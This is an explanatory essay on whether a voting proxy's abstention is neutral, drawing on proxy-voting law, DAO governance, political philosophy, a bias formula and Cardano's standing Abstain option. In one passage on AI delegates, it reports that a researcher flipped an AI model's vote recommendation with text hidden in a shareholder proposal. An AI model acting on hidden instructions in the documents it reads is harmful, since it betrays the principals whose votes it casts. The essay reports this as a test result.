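# Why a voting proxy's abstention is not a neutral choice

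## Voting proxies and the issues their principals never addressed

A voting proxy is a person, firm or AI system that votes for someone else, called the principal, with the principal's authority. In a familiar small-scale case, a flat owner who can't get to the residents' meeting signs a slip that lets a neighbour vote for her. Proxy voting also happens on a very large scale, because people who save through an index fund normally leave it to the fund's manager to vote the shares the fund holds.

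Proxies are also common in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members hold tokens and vote on how to run shared software or spend a shared treasury. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that most of the DAOs in its survey let members pass their votes to a delegate, who gets no right to the member's money. In every proxy relationship, one person votes and another lives with the result. People accept this because following every vote takes attention they don't have. The DAO Indexed Finance nearly lost treasury money to a proposal because so few members were watching. Many voted against it at the last minute, after a prominent member raised the alarm.

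### Where the silences come from

To leave no gaps, a principal would have to see the agenda in advance, form a view on each item and write it down clearly enough for someone else to act on. Almost nobody does this. California's November 2024 ballot had 10 statewide propositions, plus races for judges, school boards and water districts, and the official voter guide ran to 128 pages. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* reports that most voters its author knows research the top of the ballot carefully, skim some of the rest, and are guessing or leaving blanks by the time they reach "Superior Court Judge, Office No. 39". Voters who can't keep up with their own ballot are unlikely to instruct a proxy on every item.

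Institutions' written voting policies still leave gaps. Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos, in *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, describe software that applies an investor's written voting policy to company ballots. Two institutions tried it in 2026 alongside their existing processes. Turning policy prose into working rules exposed ambiguities that staff had until then settled informally or without noticing. Koster and colleagues estimate that about 90% of items are straightforward and the last 10% need judgment. This is a rule of thumb, and they have a product to sell, so the exact share shouldn't carry much weight. More importantly, they observe that the high-stakes items are often the novel and contested ones, which a policy written last year is least likely to cover.

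Sometimes the principal has said nothing about voting. The *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, December 2026 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, restates that a client can implicitly give an adviser authority to vote. For example, a contract may grant the adviser broad discretion without mentioning votes, which leaves the adviser with a ballot but no instructions.

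An unaddressed issue is a question put to the vote on which the principal gave no instruction. It can take judgment to decide whether an instruction covers a given question. "Always vote with the board" settles every question on which the board has a position, but "I care about transparency" doesn't settle whether the company should pay for another report. On any one issue, a principal is specified if her stated views settle how to vote, and silent otherwise. A silent principal may still hold a strong opinion that she never thought to mention, or she might quickly form one if she heard the question.

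### Four things a proxy can do

A proxy with a ballot and no instruction has these options:

1. Abstain, which means voting neither yes nor no.
2. Ask the principal.
3. Cast an inferred vote, on its own estimate of what the principal would choose.
4. Follow a fixed rule that requires no knowledge of this principal. Under mirror voting, for instance, the uninstructed votes go yes and no in the same proportions as the instructed ones.

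Of the four options, only asking gets new information from the principal, but it uses up the attention she appointed a proxy to save. Koster and colleagues' software does a version of this. When the policy is ambiguous or there is too little evidence, it sends the item to a human reviewer with a list of points to consider. But the reviewer works for the institution, so the savers whose money is at stake are still not consulted. Pass-through voting comes closer to consulting them, because a fund's investors state their preferences or pick from a menu of voting policies, and the fund divides its votes to match (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). More than 900 US funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier.

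Many principals won't answer, however. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports turnout in company votes of about 30% among individual investors and 77% among institutions. A direct question from a principal's own proxy may get more replies than a mailed ballot, but the proxy will still need one of the other three options for principals who never reply.

To infer a vote, a proxy needs some evidence about the principal and a way of getting from that evidence to a vote. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of language models as stand-ins for voters, gives a model a written profile of a person and a policy proposal, and asks it for a reason and a vote. The model must vote "Yes" or "No", so it can't abstain however little the profile tells it. The study also compares instructions to act as a delegate, who follows the person's own wishes, with instructions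 to act as a trustee, who looks to long-term interests. The same person's predicted vote can change depending on which instructions the model gets. Here, an inferred vote means the delegate's estimate of what the principal would choose, which may differ from what would be good for her.

A proxy that follows a fixed rule does not have to guess what each principal wants. One such rule is market mirroring, in which a block of passive shares follows the proportions of the other votes cast. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) distinguishes it from rules that copy the company's management or the recommendations of proxy advisers, the firms that sell voting advice to investors.

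Whether a voting rule counts as a client's instruction depends on who chose it. Goldman Sachs plans a programme in which individual shareholders can enrol to have their shares follow the board's recommendations at every meeting, and Hunter notes that they can still change their vote on a particular proposal. A shareholder who enrols has addressed every future issue, so her preference counts as specified. If a proxy adopts the same rule on its own for clients who have never mentioned the board, it casts the same votes, but those clients still haven't specified a preference.

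The rules that people choose for themselves are also a poor guide to what silent people would want. In the asset manager Vanguard's pass-through programme, 38% of selections, weighted by assets, were for following the board and 1% were for mirror voting, but these figures cover only the investors who picked a policy.

### Abstention, absence and the blank ballot

*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used language models to sort the choices on ballots into categories. The instructions define "abstain" as a choice that "leaves the decision to other voters". This is the ordinary understanding of an abstention, and it assumes that an abstainer takes no part in the decision.

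Absences and blank ballots look much like abstentions on a results sheet, since they also add nothing to the yes or no column. An absent voter takes no part in the vote, so nothing goes on record. At Goldman's 2025 meeting, roughly a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for two executives, but holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote, and the tally can't show what they thought. A voter who hands in a blank ballot may have declined to answer, missed the page, or given up partway through a long ballot, and the paper looks the same in each case.

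An abstention is a decision, because the proxy has seen the question and chosen neither side. If the ballot has no "abstain" option, the voting record doesn't distinguish a proxy that considered the question carefully and abstained from one that never read it.

US company law shows why abstaining should be distinguished from not voting at all. Company meetings need a quorum, a minimum number of shares present, before they can decide anything. *Mirroring the Market* (Atkinson and Macey, 2026) explains that once a shareholder sends in a proxy instruction on any item, the shares count as present for the entire meeting. If the shareholder sends in nothing, they don't. The SEC relies on this distinction in its guidance. An adviser and a client may agree that the adviser won't vote at all or that it will always vote "abstain", and the SEC notes that abstaining could help companies reach their quorum.

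### AI systems as proxies

None of this depends on AI, but cheap software makes it practical to give many more people a proxy on many more ballots. Several projects are working toward this, and they vary a lot in how much of the voting the software does.

In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, cut its ties with the two largest proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. Fortune (2026) reported that it would rely solely on Proxy IQ, an internal "AI-driven voting platform". The internal memo quoted by The Daily Upside describes a tool that aggregates and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, and Private Banker International adds that Proxy IQ produces recommendations for portfolio managers. On that account there is still a person between the software and the ballot, so Proxy IQ is better described as an adviser to a human proxy than as a voting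 platform.

The DAO projects aim to have AI cast votes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in February 2026 that members of online organisations use personal AI agents to vote for them, with a rule for when an agent should stop and ask. The NEAR Foundation, which oversees another blockchain, is developing AI delegates in response to low turnout. In the description of his talk *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Rettig (2025), a researcher at the foundation, wrote of building "an AI President to govern NEAR". In a Cointelegraph story that MEXC reposted, he set out a more gradual plan that starts with something like a chatbot, moves to delegates for large groups, and ends with a "digital twin" that learns each member's preferences and acts on them. He said the work was still in development. Simpler agents already vote. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites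 the UOMI Network, where agents cast tokenholders' votes according to preset rules.

The most detailed account of an AI proxy meeting an unaddressed issue comes from the political scientist with the long California ballot. He worked with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to write an overview of his views on corporate governance. It said that he favoured transparency, was sceptical of concentrated power and disliked proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He then gave the model a real shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The overview set out general principles, and the model had to work out how they applied to the proposal. It recommended voting no, on the ground that the human rights framing hid a contested ideological question outside the company's purview, and he recognised the reasoning as his own.

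The result is impressive but shaky. A preference for transparency alone could just as easily have led to a yes vote on a proposal for more reporting. This was also a single case, judged only by the person who wrote the brief, and he later flipped the recommendation with text hidden in the proposal. In a second test, he had a model vote on 35 real proposals according to ISS's principles. With the right prompt, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them, but small changes to the prompt's wording changed that figure noticeably.

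Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, ended a January 2026 speech by promoting AI agents that would read hundreds of proxy statements and make recommendations based on an adviser's stated values. He added that people would need to review the output. The full speech is available on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*.

The choice of how to handle a principal's silence also affects more votes when the proxy is software. A neighbour who holds one signed slip and abstains withholds one vote, while a developer who sets a product to abstain whenever instructions don't cover an issue makes that choice for every user. Many users tend to have left no instructions on a new issue, so the product can withhold many votes on the same question.

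### A hundred principals

In a hypothetical organisation, each of the 100 members has one vote and a proxy to cast it. Forty members have specified how they want to vote on a proposal, 24 for and 16 against, and their proxies vote accordingly. The other 60 have given no instructions. If someone asked them and gave them time to think, 22 would say yes and 38 would say no, but nobody has asked, so their proxies do not know this.

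| Principals | Number | Yes | No | What their proxies know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | 40 | 24 | 16 | How each principal wants to vote |
| Silent | 60 | 22 (if asked) | 38 (if asked) | Nothing that settles this issue |

The numbers are invented and deliberately make the two groups lean in opposite directions. Real silent principals might well agree with the specified ones, and the sixty proxies cannot tell which is the case.

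Each of the sixty proxies could ask its principal, infer the principal's view, or mirror the votes of others. Suppose each abstains instead, reasoning that it has no mandate to vote yes or no and that the people who expressed a view should decide. Have the proxies stayed out of the decision?

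## What it means for an abstention to be neutral

The sixty proxies would probably say that they stayed neutral. "Neutral" can mean at least four things here, and an abstention can be neutral in one sense but not the others.

An abstention is neutral in intention if the proxy isn't trying to help either side. It is neutral in justification if the proxy's reason for abstaining favours neither side. "I have no instruction" is a neutral reason, but "my client wants this to pass and it will pass without me" is not. An abstention is neutral in effect if it doesn't change the outcome. It is neutral between the parties if it helps or hinders the yes and no camps equally.

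The proxies can fairly claim neutral intentions, because none of them minds which way the vote goes. Their justification, that the people who expressed a view should decide, is less neutral. It favours neither yes nor no, but it does favour members who left instructions over members who didn't, and a silent member could reasonably object to it. In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa (2010) quotes the legal theorist Michael Perry, who thinks any defence of a contested choice, including the choice to be neutral, favours some idea of what is good over others. Perry had governments in mind, but "uninstructed votes shouldn't count" is also a position on how an organisation ought to run.

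Political philosophers have long argued about which sense of neutrality matters, mostly because they want to know whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. According to *Neutrality, Political*, a chapter on that debate, the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact depends on the deeper values that made neutrality attractive. The philosopher Alan Patten develops a third conception instead of choosing between neutrality of intentions and neutrality of effects. For proxies, too, the sense that matters depends on what the principal is worried about. A member should care about her proxy's intentions if she suspects it of having its own agenda, and about its effects if she is afraid that it will change results without her approval.

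Joseph Raz, in a definition Iwasa quotes from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls someone neutral between the parties to a conflict only if they can affect how both parties fare, they help or hinder both equally, and they do so because the effect is equal. Raz calls this principled neutrality. If the equal effect is an accident of something done for other reasons, he calls it by-product neutrality. Because neutrality requires the ability to affect the parties, a passer-by with no vote is uninvolved rather than neutral about the proposal, whereas a proxy holding a ballot is involved even if it would prefer not to be.

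Raz also borrows an example from Alan Montefiore's *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975). Two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father refuses to intervene or helps both equally. The father may be neutral between them, but the younger child will find it an odd sort of neutrality. Raz concludes that acting neutrally is different from acting fairly.

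The hundred-member organisation has the same structure. If all sixty proxies abstain, yes leads 24 to 16. If they instead cast 30 votes for each side, yes leads 54 to 46. The lead is eight votes in both cases because equal treatment preserves the existing lead. A member of the no camp who suspects that most of the silent members agree with her could make the same complaint as the younger child.

### Neutral compared with what?

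Anyone who claims that an abstention left the outcome alone needs a baseline, an account of what the outcome would otherwise have been. Raz shows how hard it is to choose one with the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no relations with either country, but suppose it could have sold them something useful that only one of them was short of. If withholding the goods hinders the country that lacks them, Uruguay must start selling to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding, a country that starts supplying one side after the fighting begins has broken its neutrality. Raz concludes that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline, that there are always several baselines, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one.

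Wojciech Sadurski replies that the warring parties' rational expectations determine the baseline. Neither country expected supplies from Uruguay, so Uruguay hindered neither by not sending any. Iwasa objects that reasonable people can form different expectations in the same circumstances. Sadurski's reply works better for proxies than for wars, because a principal and a proxy can write their expectations down. A client who has agreed that her adviser will always abstain, as the SEC's guidance allows, can't complain when it does. But the sixty silent members never made such an agreement, so their baseline is still undecided.

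Three possible definitions of a neutral abstention are worth testing under a votes-cast majority rule. Under this rule, abstentions don't count, and a proposal passes if yes votes exceed no votes and fails if they tie.

| What the sixty silent members are assumed to do | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't exist | 24 | 16 | Passes |
| They vote as they would if asked | 46 | 54 | Fails |
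| Each votes at random | 54 on average | 46 on average | Passes about 82% of the time |

Abstention is neutral compared with an organisation in which the silent members don't exist, because the tally is the same. Rules that count turnout or total membership can still make the outcome differ. People probably have this comparison in mind when they call abstention "doing nothing". It's a strange one for a proxy to rely on, though, because the members do exist and each has someone holding her vote. The comparison leaves those members out, so it can't show whether they lose anything when their proxies abstain.

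If the baseline is how the principals would have voted, the abstentions reversed the result. This baseline respects the principals' wishes, but the proxies don't know what those wishes are. It also tests faithfulness more than neutrality. A proxy could satisfy it by voting no for a principal who wanted no, and nobody would call that vote neutral.

Having each proxy vote by its own coin toss, which looks like an even-handed compromise, would preserve the eight-vote lead on average. It would also create a roughly 18% chance that enough proxies would vote no to tie or defeat the proposal, whereas their abstentions made it certain to pass. If a single operator tossed one coin for all sixty, the proposal would pass 84 to 16 on heads and fail 24 to 76 on tails.

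Raz may go too far in saying that nothing could favour one baseline over another, because an agreement between principal and proxy, for example, could. But without such an agreement, a proxy that claims to have had no effect is relying on a comparison it hasn't defended.

### When the vote would decide the outcome

Another argument avoids the dispute about baselines, because it compares abstaining only with the two votes the proxy could have cast:

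1. The proposal will either pass or fail.
2. If everyone else's votes stay the same, a yes from this proxy would pass the proposal and a no would defeat it.
3. If the proxy abstains, the proposal still either passes or fails.
4. If it passes, abstaining had the result that a yes would have had. If it fails, abstaining had the result that a no would have had.

The proxy had three options but there were only two possible outcomes, so abstaining had to have the same result as one of the votes.

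The second premise is that the proxy is pivotal, meaning that a different choice by the proxy would change the outcome. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, point out that the meaning of "pivotal" varies slightly with whether the alternative to a vote is the opposite vote or an abstention, and with whether the number of voters is odd or even. Let *d* be the yes lead among all the other votes, with ties failing as before. A yes makes the lead *d* + 1, a no makes it *d* − 1, and an abstention leaves it at *d*, so the proxy is pivotal only when *d* is 0 or 1. If the others have split 20 to 20, an abstention leaves a tie and the proposal fails, just as it would with a no. If they have split 21 to 20, an abstention lets the proposal pass, just as a yes would. Whether a pivotal abstention works as a yes or a no therefore depends on whether an odd or even number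 of other people voted, which has nothing to do with the principal or the merits of the proposal.

Breaking ties by lot creates an exception, because abstaining can then have a different effect from voting either yes or no. If the other voters are split 20 to 20, a yes passes the proposal and a no defeats it, but an abstention gives each side an even chance. The abstention treats the two camps equally, but it doesn't leave the decision to the other voters, because the lot settles the tie. A quorum can create another exception of the same kind.

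A proxy that abstains usually doesn't know which side it is helping. This is good evidence that its intentions are neutral, but it doesn't make the abstention neutral in effect. A person who pulls one of two unmarked levers also helps one side without knowing which.

Two choices with the same outcome can still differ in other ways. If a proposal passes 21 to 20 with one abstention, the record shows less support than 22 to 20 would. Margins can matter after the vote. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick, 2021) observes that politicians behave differently after a landslide than after a narrow win. An abstaining proxy keeps its principal's name off the winning side, but when the count is as close as 21 to 20, abstaining can still affect who wins.

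### One default for thousands of proxies

Few votes are close enough for one ballot to decide them. *Voting for Less than the Best* (Ridge 2021) cites an analysis of the 2008 US presidential election that put an average American's chance of deciding the result at about 1 in 60 million, ranging from about 1 in 10 million in swing states to about 1 in a billion in safe states. Brennan and Sayre-McCord give a much higher upper limit of around 1 in 12,500 for a presidential race, but say the true figure is almost certainly smaller. The method is controversial, but nobody in this debate thinks the chance is large.

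A single vote is more likely to be pivotal in a small organisation. If 99 other members vote by tossing fair coins, the hundredth has about an 8% chance of being pivotal. That is close to the best case, though. In the running example, no single proxy is pivotal. With the other fifty-nine abstaining, one proxy can make the count 25 to 16 or 24 to 17, and the proposal passes regardless. If sixty neighbours each held one signed slip and decided separately, each could truthfully say her own abstention changed nothing.

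A company that runs the proxies can't say this. Suppose the organisation grows to 10,000 members and everything else grows in proportion. Of the 4,000 specified members, 2,400 want yes and 1,600 want no. Of the 6,000 silent members, 4,500 use the same AI proxy, whose developer must decide what it does without instructions. These 4,500 members are split in the same proportion as the other silent members, so 1,650 would say yes and 2,850 would say no. The remaining 1,500 silent members have proxies that abstain.

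| What the 4,500 proxies do | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abstain | 2,400 | 1,600 | Passes |
| All vote yes | 6,900 | 1,600 | Passes |
| All vote no | 2,400 | 6,100 | Fails |
| Each votes as its principal would | 4,050 | 4,450 | Fails |

The developer's single choice of default is pivotal. A default of abstain has the same result as a default of yes. No sensible developer would have every proxy vote no, so the last row is the fairer comparison, and the default changes the outcome there too.

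A single vote is pivotal at two values of the lead, 0 and 1. A bloc of *k* votes that all go the same way is pivotal at 2*k* values, from 1 − *k* to *k*, so a bloc of 4,500 proxies is pivotal at 9,000. These leads aren't all equally likely, but a developer with this many users can no longer excuse an abstention, as an individual voter can, on the grounds that it is very unlikely to change the result.

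This reply has limits. In the example, a developer with 500 proxies couldn't have changed the outcome whatever default it chose. With 800, it could have defeated the proposal, but only by voting them all no. Faithful votes would have changed the result only if the developer ran at least 3,000 proxies. The developer also sets the default before it knows what the proposals will be, so it is choosing a policy that will be harmless on some votes and decisive on others.

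### Acts, omissions and the bystander's excuse

Many people would grant all this and still think abstaining is less serious than voting. Brennan and Sayre-McCord say that people tend to hold someone who voted for the winner partly responsible for the result, someone who abstained less so, and someone who voted for the loser least of all. They compare this thinking to the distinction between killing and letting die. Abstaining is a choice, but it seems more passive than voting.

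In *Why Citizens Should Vote*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1999) tried to explain how voters can be responsible for results they didn't decide. Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, retell his example of ten friends who push a car out of a snowbank when three would have been enough. No single push was necessary, yet each contributed, and each friend deserves some thanks. Goldman likewise treats every vote for the winner as a partial cause of the victory, even in a landslide.

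Goldman doesn't treat abstentions quite like votes. As Ridge explains, Goldman pictures an election as a set of opposing forces. An abstention isn't one of those forces, so it doesn't cause anyone's victory. An abstainer can still bear some causal responsibility, because she could have added a force on the other side. Goldman writes that people who "sit on the sidelines" may not escape partial blame if a bad candidate wins. Their share of the blame is smaller than that of the people who voted for the candidate.

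Unlike Goldman's abstainer, who could have worked out which candidate was better and voted accordingly, a proxy with a silent principal may have no idea which vote would serve her. A random vote is as likely to hurt her as to help her. But Goldman's account is about why people should vote after getting enough information, as a passage quoted by Brennan and Sayre-McCord makes clear. Ignorance therefore doesn't fully excuse a proxy that could easily have asked the principal or looked at what it already knew about her.

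*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) takes a different view of causation from Goldman's. In its main example, two workers at a chemical plant must each press a button at the same moment to prevent an explosion, and neither does. Sartorio argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion, because neither could have prevented it alone. She holds that their joint failure caused it, and that each worker is responsible for the explosion because each is responsible for the joint failure. She applies this to an election with 100 potential voters, in which a bad candidate gets 30 votes, a good one gets 20, and 50 people abstain who would all have supported the good one. Eleven more votes would have changed the result. On her account, no single abstention caused the bad outcome, but the shortage of eleven votes did, and the abstainers share responsibility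 for that shortage.

Nick uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. On Nick's account, non-voters can be causally responsible for a result if there were enough of them to change it. The silent members' proxies meet that condition, since there were sixty abstentions and the lead was eight.

However, Sartorio's argument depends on the workers having behaved badly. She changes the story so that a machine controls the second button and the button sticks. The worker who ignored the first button is then lucky, and is responsible only for failing to try, not for the explosion. Proxies that abstain because they honestly can't tell what their principals want haven't obviously behaved badly. An AI proxy's abstention may also seem more like the stuck button than the lazy worker, but somebody designed the proxy to abstain whenever its instructions run out, and that person's conduct can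 still be judged.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord doubt that being a partial cause should guide anyone's choices. They imagine seven coastguards, a large boat that needs a crew of six to rescue 140 people, and a small boat that one person could take out to save somebody else. A coastguard who wants to be part of the bigger rescue may join the six who don't need her and leave the one person to drown. She should instead ask what difference she can make. This is a good objection to Goldman's reasons for voting. It helps the neighbour with one slip, but not the developer with 4,500 proxies, whose choice made a difference by any of these accounts.

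Some of the appeal of abstaining may also come from omission bias, the tendency to accept a higher risk of harm from inaction in order to avoid causing harm. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Most people refused the vaccine unless its risk was well below 9 in 10,000, and the highest risk the reluctant would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000. They were even more reluctant when told that some children were at special risk from the vaccine, though no test could identify those children and the overall risk was unchanged. A proxy is in a similar position when it knows that its principal would have a view but cannot find out what it is.

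These choices were hypothetical, and the word "bias" implies an error. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die is expressing a moral view, not miscalculating. The preference also isn't universal. In a related experiment, 10 of 33 people judged a harmful act worse than the matching omission, none judged the omission worse, and the rest saw no difference. The research helps explain why abstention feels safe, but it can't settle whether that feeling is justified.

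Ritov and Baron also found that the preference reversed, in favour of acting, when people saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected. A proxy is much closer to that decision-maker than to a bystander, because it agreed to vote on behalf of a principal who may have stopped paying attention as a result. The workers in Sartorio's story had a similar role, since preventing accidents was their job.

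In another of her examples, someone promises to water a friend's plant and lets it die. People blame that person and not the Queen of England, who didn't water it either. Having promised, the person can't say the plant wasn't their responsibility, but the promise doesn't make them answerable for the friend's other plants. A proxy can still argue that its appointment never covered this issue, or that the principal would rather lose a vote than have someone guess it. These could be good reasons to abstain, but each is a claim about what the principal authorised or wanted, and the proxy has to support it just as it would have to support a yes or a no.

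## How abstention shifts weight to the people who stated views

Under a votes-cast majority, each vote is worth 1/*N* of the total if all *N* members vote. If a share *s* of them abstains, only *N*(1 − *s*) votes remain, and each is worth 1/(*N*(1 − *s*)). In the running example *s* is 0.6, so the vote of each of the forty specified members rises from 1/100 of the total to 1/40, which is two and a half times as much.

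Voting rules commonly give an abstention the same effect on the result as not voting. For example, the volunteers who develop the programming language PHP drafted a policy that would add a formal "Abstain" option on these terms. The option would let people show they had no strong feelings instead of appearing to have missed the vote.

A vote can gain weight without gaining as much power to decide the result. If the number of coin-tossing voters falls from a hundred to forty, each voter's chance of being pivotal rises from 8% to about 12.5%. A vote's weight grows by a factor of 2.5, but its chance of deciding the result grows only by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 2.5.

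An abstainer gets nothing in return for the weight she gives up, unless unusual rules let her carry her vote into a later round. The arrangement looks fair because her weight goes to both yes and no voters. Whether this changes the result depends on how the abstainers would have voted.

### Working out the bias

Let *p* be the share of specified members who want yes, and *q* the share of silent members who would say yes if asked. If everyone votes, the yes share is (1 − *s*)*p* + *s* × *q*. If the silent members abstain, it is *p*. Subtract the first from the second and the bias is:

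*s* × (*p* − *q*)

In the running example, this is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.367) = 0.14. The abstentions raise the yes share by 14 percentage points, from 46% to 60%, which reverses the result.

Under this formula, even a large difference of opinion between the two groups barely moves the yes share if hardly anyone abstains, and no number of abstentions moves it if the groups agree. The next table keeps the two groups' opinions from the example and changes only how many members are silent.

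| Share abstaining | Weight of each remaining vote | Yes share if everyone voted | Yes share with abstentions | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 57.7% | 60% | 2.3 points |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 53.0% | 60% | 7 points |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 46.0% | 60% | 14 points |
| 90% | 10 times | 39.0% | 60% | 21 points |

The abstentions start to reverse the result when about 43% of members are silent. The recorded result is 60% yes in every row, so nobody could tell from that percentage which row applied.

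A proxy operator usually knows *s*, since it can count its own clients without instructions, and it learns *p* once the votes are in, but it doesn't know *q*. In the example, the sixty silent members could all favour the proposal or all oppose it, so the yes share with everyone voting could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. The operator can be sure that the abstentions didn't change the result only if the winning side's lead is larger than the number of abstainers. The lead can't be that large if half or more of the members abstain. Even if all forty voters in the example had voted yes, the sixty silent members could have outvoted them.

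The lead doesn't make the result certain, but it does show how lopsided the silent group would have to be to change it. Yes leads by eight, so the silent members would have to favor no by at least eight, a split of 26 to 34 or wider. That isn't an extreme split, and a careful operator would want some reason to rule it out. If the specified members had voted 38 to 2, the silent members would have to split 12 to 48 or wider, and the operator could reasonably worry less.

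### Abstention unrelated to preference

Suppose instead that silence is unrelated to opinion. The organisation still has 46 members who would say yes and 54 who would say no, but the forty who left instructions are a random sample of the hundred. Then, on average, *p* and *q* are equal and the bias is zero.

Random abstention favours neither side in advance, but any particular draw of forty can still be unrepresentative. The yes share averages 46% across draws, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the proposal passes about 19% of the time. It would always fail if everyone voted.

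This kind of error shrinks as organisations grow. With 10,000 members and 4,000 random voters, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6 points, and the chance that a proposal with 46% support passes is negligible. But if the silent members differ from the others as they do in the running example, the bias makes the yes share 14 points too high whether the organisation has a hundred members or a million.

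In the organisation of 10,000, a gap of a single percentage point between the two groups moves the yes share by 0.6 points, as much as chance typically would in a random draw. An operator with thousands of clients can therefore rely on their silence being random only if it is almost exactly so, and people who leave instructions may differ from people who don't in age, wealth, interest and much else.

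### Cardano's standing option to abstain

The blockchain Cardano has an abstaining proxy built into its voting system. Holders of its currency, ada, vote on software changes and on spending from a shared treasury. Their votes count in proportion to their ada, so *s* in the formulas becomes the share of voting power that abstains.

*CIP-1694*, the specification for Cardano's voting system, lets holders delegate their votes to a registered representative or register as one themselves. It also offers two predefined options, "No Confidence" and "Abstain". Ada delegated to "No Confidence" counts as a no on everything except a motion to remove Cardano's constitutional committee, where it counts as a yes. Ada delegated to "Abstain" does not count toward the active voting stake, the total that yes votes are measured against. In effect, a holder who picks "Abstain" appoints a proxy that abstains on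 every proposal until she changes her delegation.

Holders have a financial reason to delegate their votes. They earn rewards for staking their ada, which helps run the network, but they can't withdraw them until they have delegated to a representative or to one of the two options. The designers hoped this rule would produce high participation and therefore legitimacy. An earlier draft had required a minimum amount of active voting stake. The designers dropped that requirement partly because it gave stake pool operators, who also vote on some questions, a reason to want few people registered, since their own votes would then weigh more.

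The reward rule makes people delegate, but they can choose Abstain and still collect their rewards without voting. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*, a page that tracks the system, shows that during the five-day epoch 669 in November 2026, Abstain held about 10.4 billion ada from some 203,000 delegators, or 65% of all delegated voting power. Representatives held 5.4 billion, or 34%, and No Confidence held 131 million.

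With *s* at 0.65, each remaining ada weighs nearly 2.9 times what it would if all delegated ada counted. The system also leaves out the roughly 13.7% of the representatives' power that belongs to people who have retired or stopped voting, which raises the true multiple to about 3.3.

A small group receives much of this extra weight. On the 12 most recent decisions, it took a median of six representatives to cast half the voted power. Those six would have represented roughly an eighth of all delegated ada. *DRep Voting Power Concentration*, a problem statement written for Cardano's developers, reports that power became more concentrated among representatives over about a year of votes. It adds that Cardano is still much less concentrated than many other DAOs, and that holders may have good reasons to favour the same few people. Abstain gives more weight to whichever representatives hold the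 most power, though it doesn't cause the concentration.

### What a 67% threshold comes to

A proposal to take money from the treasury needs approval from the constitutional committee, which is only supposed to judge whether the proposal is constitutional. It also needs yes votes from representatives with 67% of the active voting stake. How much support that 67% represents depends on which stake is counted in the total.

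Yes votes from roughly a fifth of all delegated ada can meet a two-thirds threshold. If every representative's ada counts, the active stake is about 5.55 billion ada, including No Confidence, and a proposal needs about 3.72 billion in yes votes, or 23% of all delegated ada. Without the inactive and retired representatives, the active stake is about 4.81 billion and the proposal needs 3.22 billion, or 20%.

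The vote on funding the Cardano Summit 2025, a conference, fits this pattern. According to the data site CardanoCube, yes votes totaled 3.87 billion ada, which was 77% of the stake that counted but 30% of all the ada then delegated.

Leaving abstentions in the total would have created a different problem. In November 2026 a treasury request would have needed 10.7 billion yes votes, nearly twice what all the representatives held, so even a unanimous vote would have failed. The designers had a good practical reason to exclude Abstain, since otherwise people who wanted no part in governance would have blocked every payment.

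The bias formula shows how much the outcome depends on people who aren't voting. Suppose 70% of the counted stake supports a request, so it passes. If the Abstain holders also voted, at least 65% of their ada would have to be in favour for the request to reach the 67% it needs. If they were evenly divided, total support would be 57% and the request would fail. They might well support it strongly, but the vote provides no evidence of whether they do.

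The specification suggests that thresholds could be higher when fewer people register to vote, rising from 51% at high registration to 75% at low. At the November 2026 figures, a 75% threshold would need yes votes from about 23% to 26% of delegated ada, only slightly more than now. The specification also says that, for legitimacy, no threshold should be below 50% of "the delegated stake". The treasury rule easily meets this standard if the phrase covers only ada that counts in a vote, but falls far short if it includes ada delegated to Abstain.

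### Saying "abstain" and saying nothing

In Cardano's voting system, the official test plan from Intersect, a Cardano membership organisation, defines the active voting stake as registered stake minus abstentions, whether a representative cast them or a holder chose the standing option to abstain. But if an active representative doesn't vote, all the ada delegated to that person counts as a no.

| What happens to the ada | How it counts on a treasury request |
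|---|---|
| Its representative votes yes | Yes |
| Its representative votes no | No |
| Its representative votes "abstain" | Left out |
| Its active representative doesn't vote | No |
| Its representative is inactive or retired | Left out |
| Its holder chose Abstain | Left out |
| Its holder chose No Confidence | No |
| Its holder never delegated it | Left out |

Representatives become inactive after not voting for a set number of epochs. According to Cardano's glossary, this keeps those with large delegations from deadlocking the system by disappearing. Their silence has the effect of a no vote until they become inactive and of an abstention afterwards, although they have done nothing different.

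Any vote, including an abstention, makes an inactive representative active again. Suppose an inactive representative returns and abstains on one proposal while four others are open. The ada delegated to that representative stays out of the first vote, but it now counts as a no in the other four until the representative votes on them.

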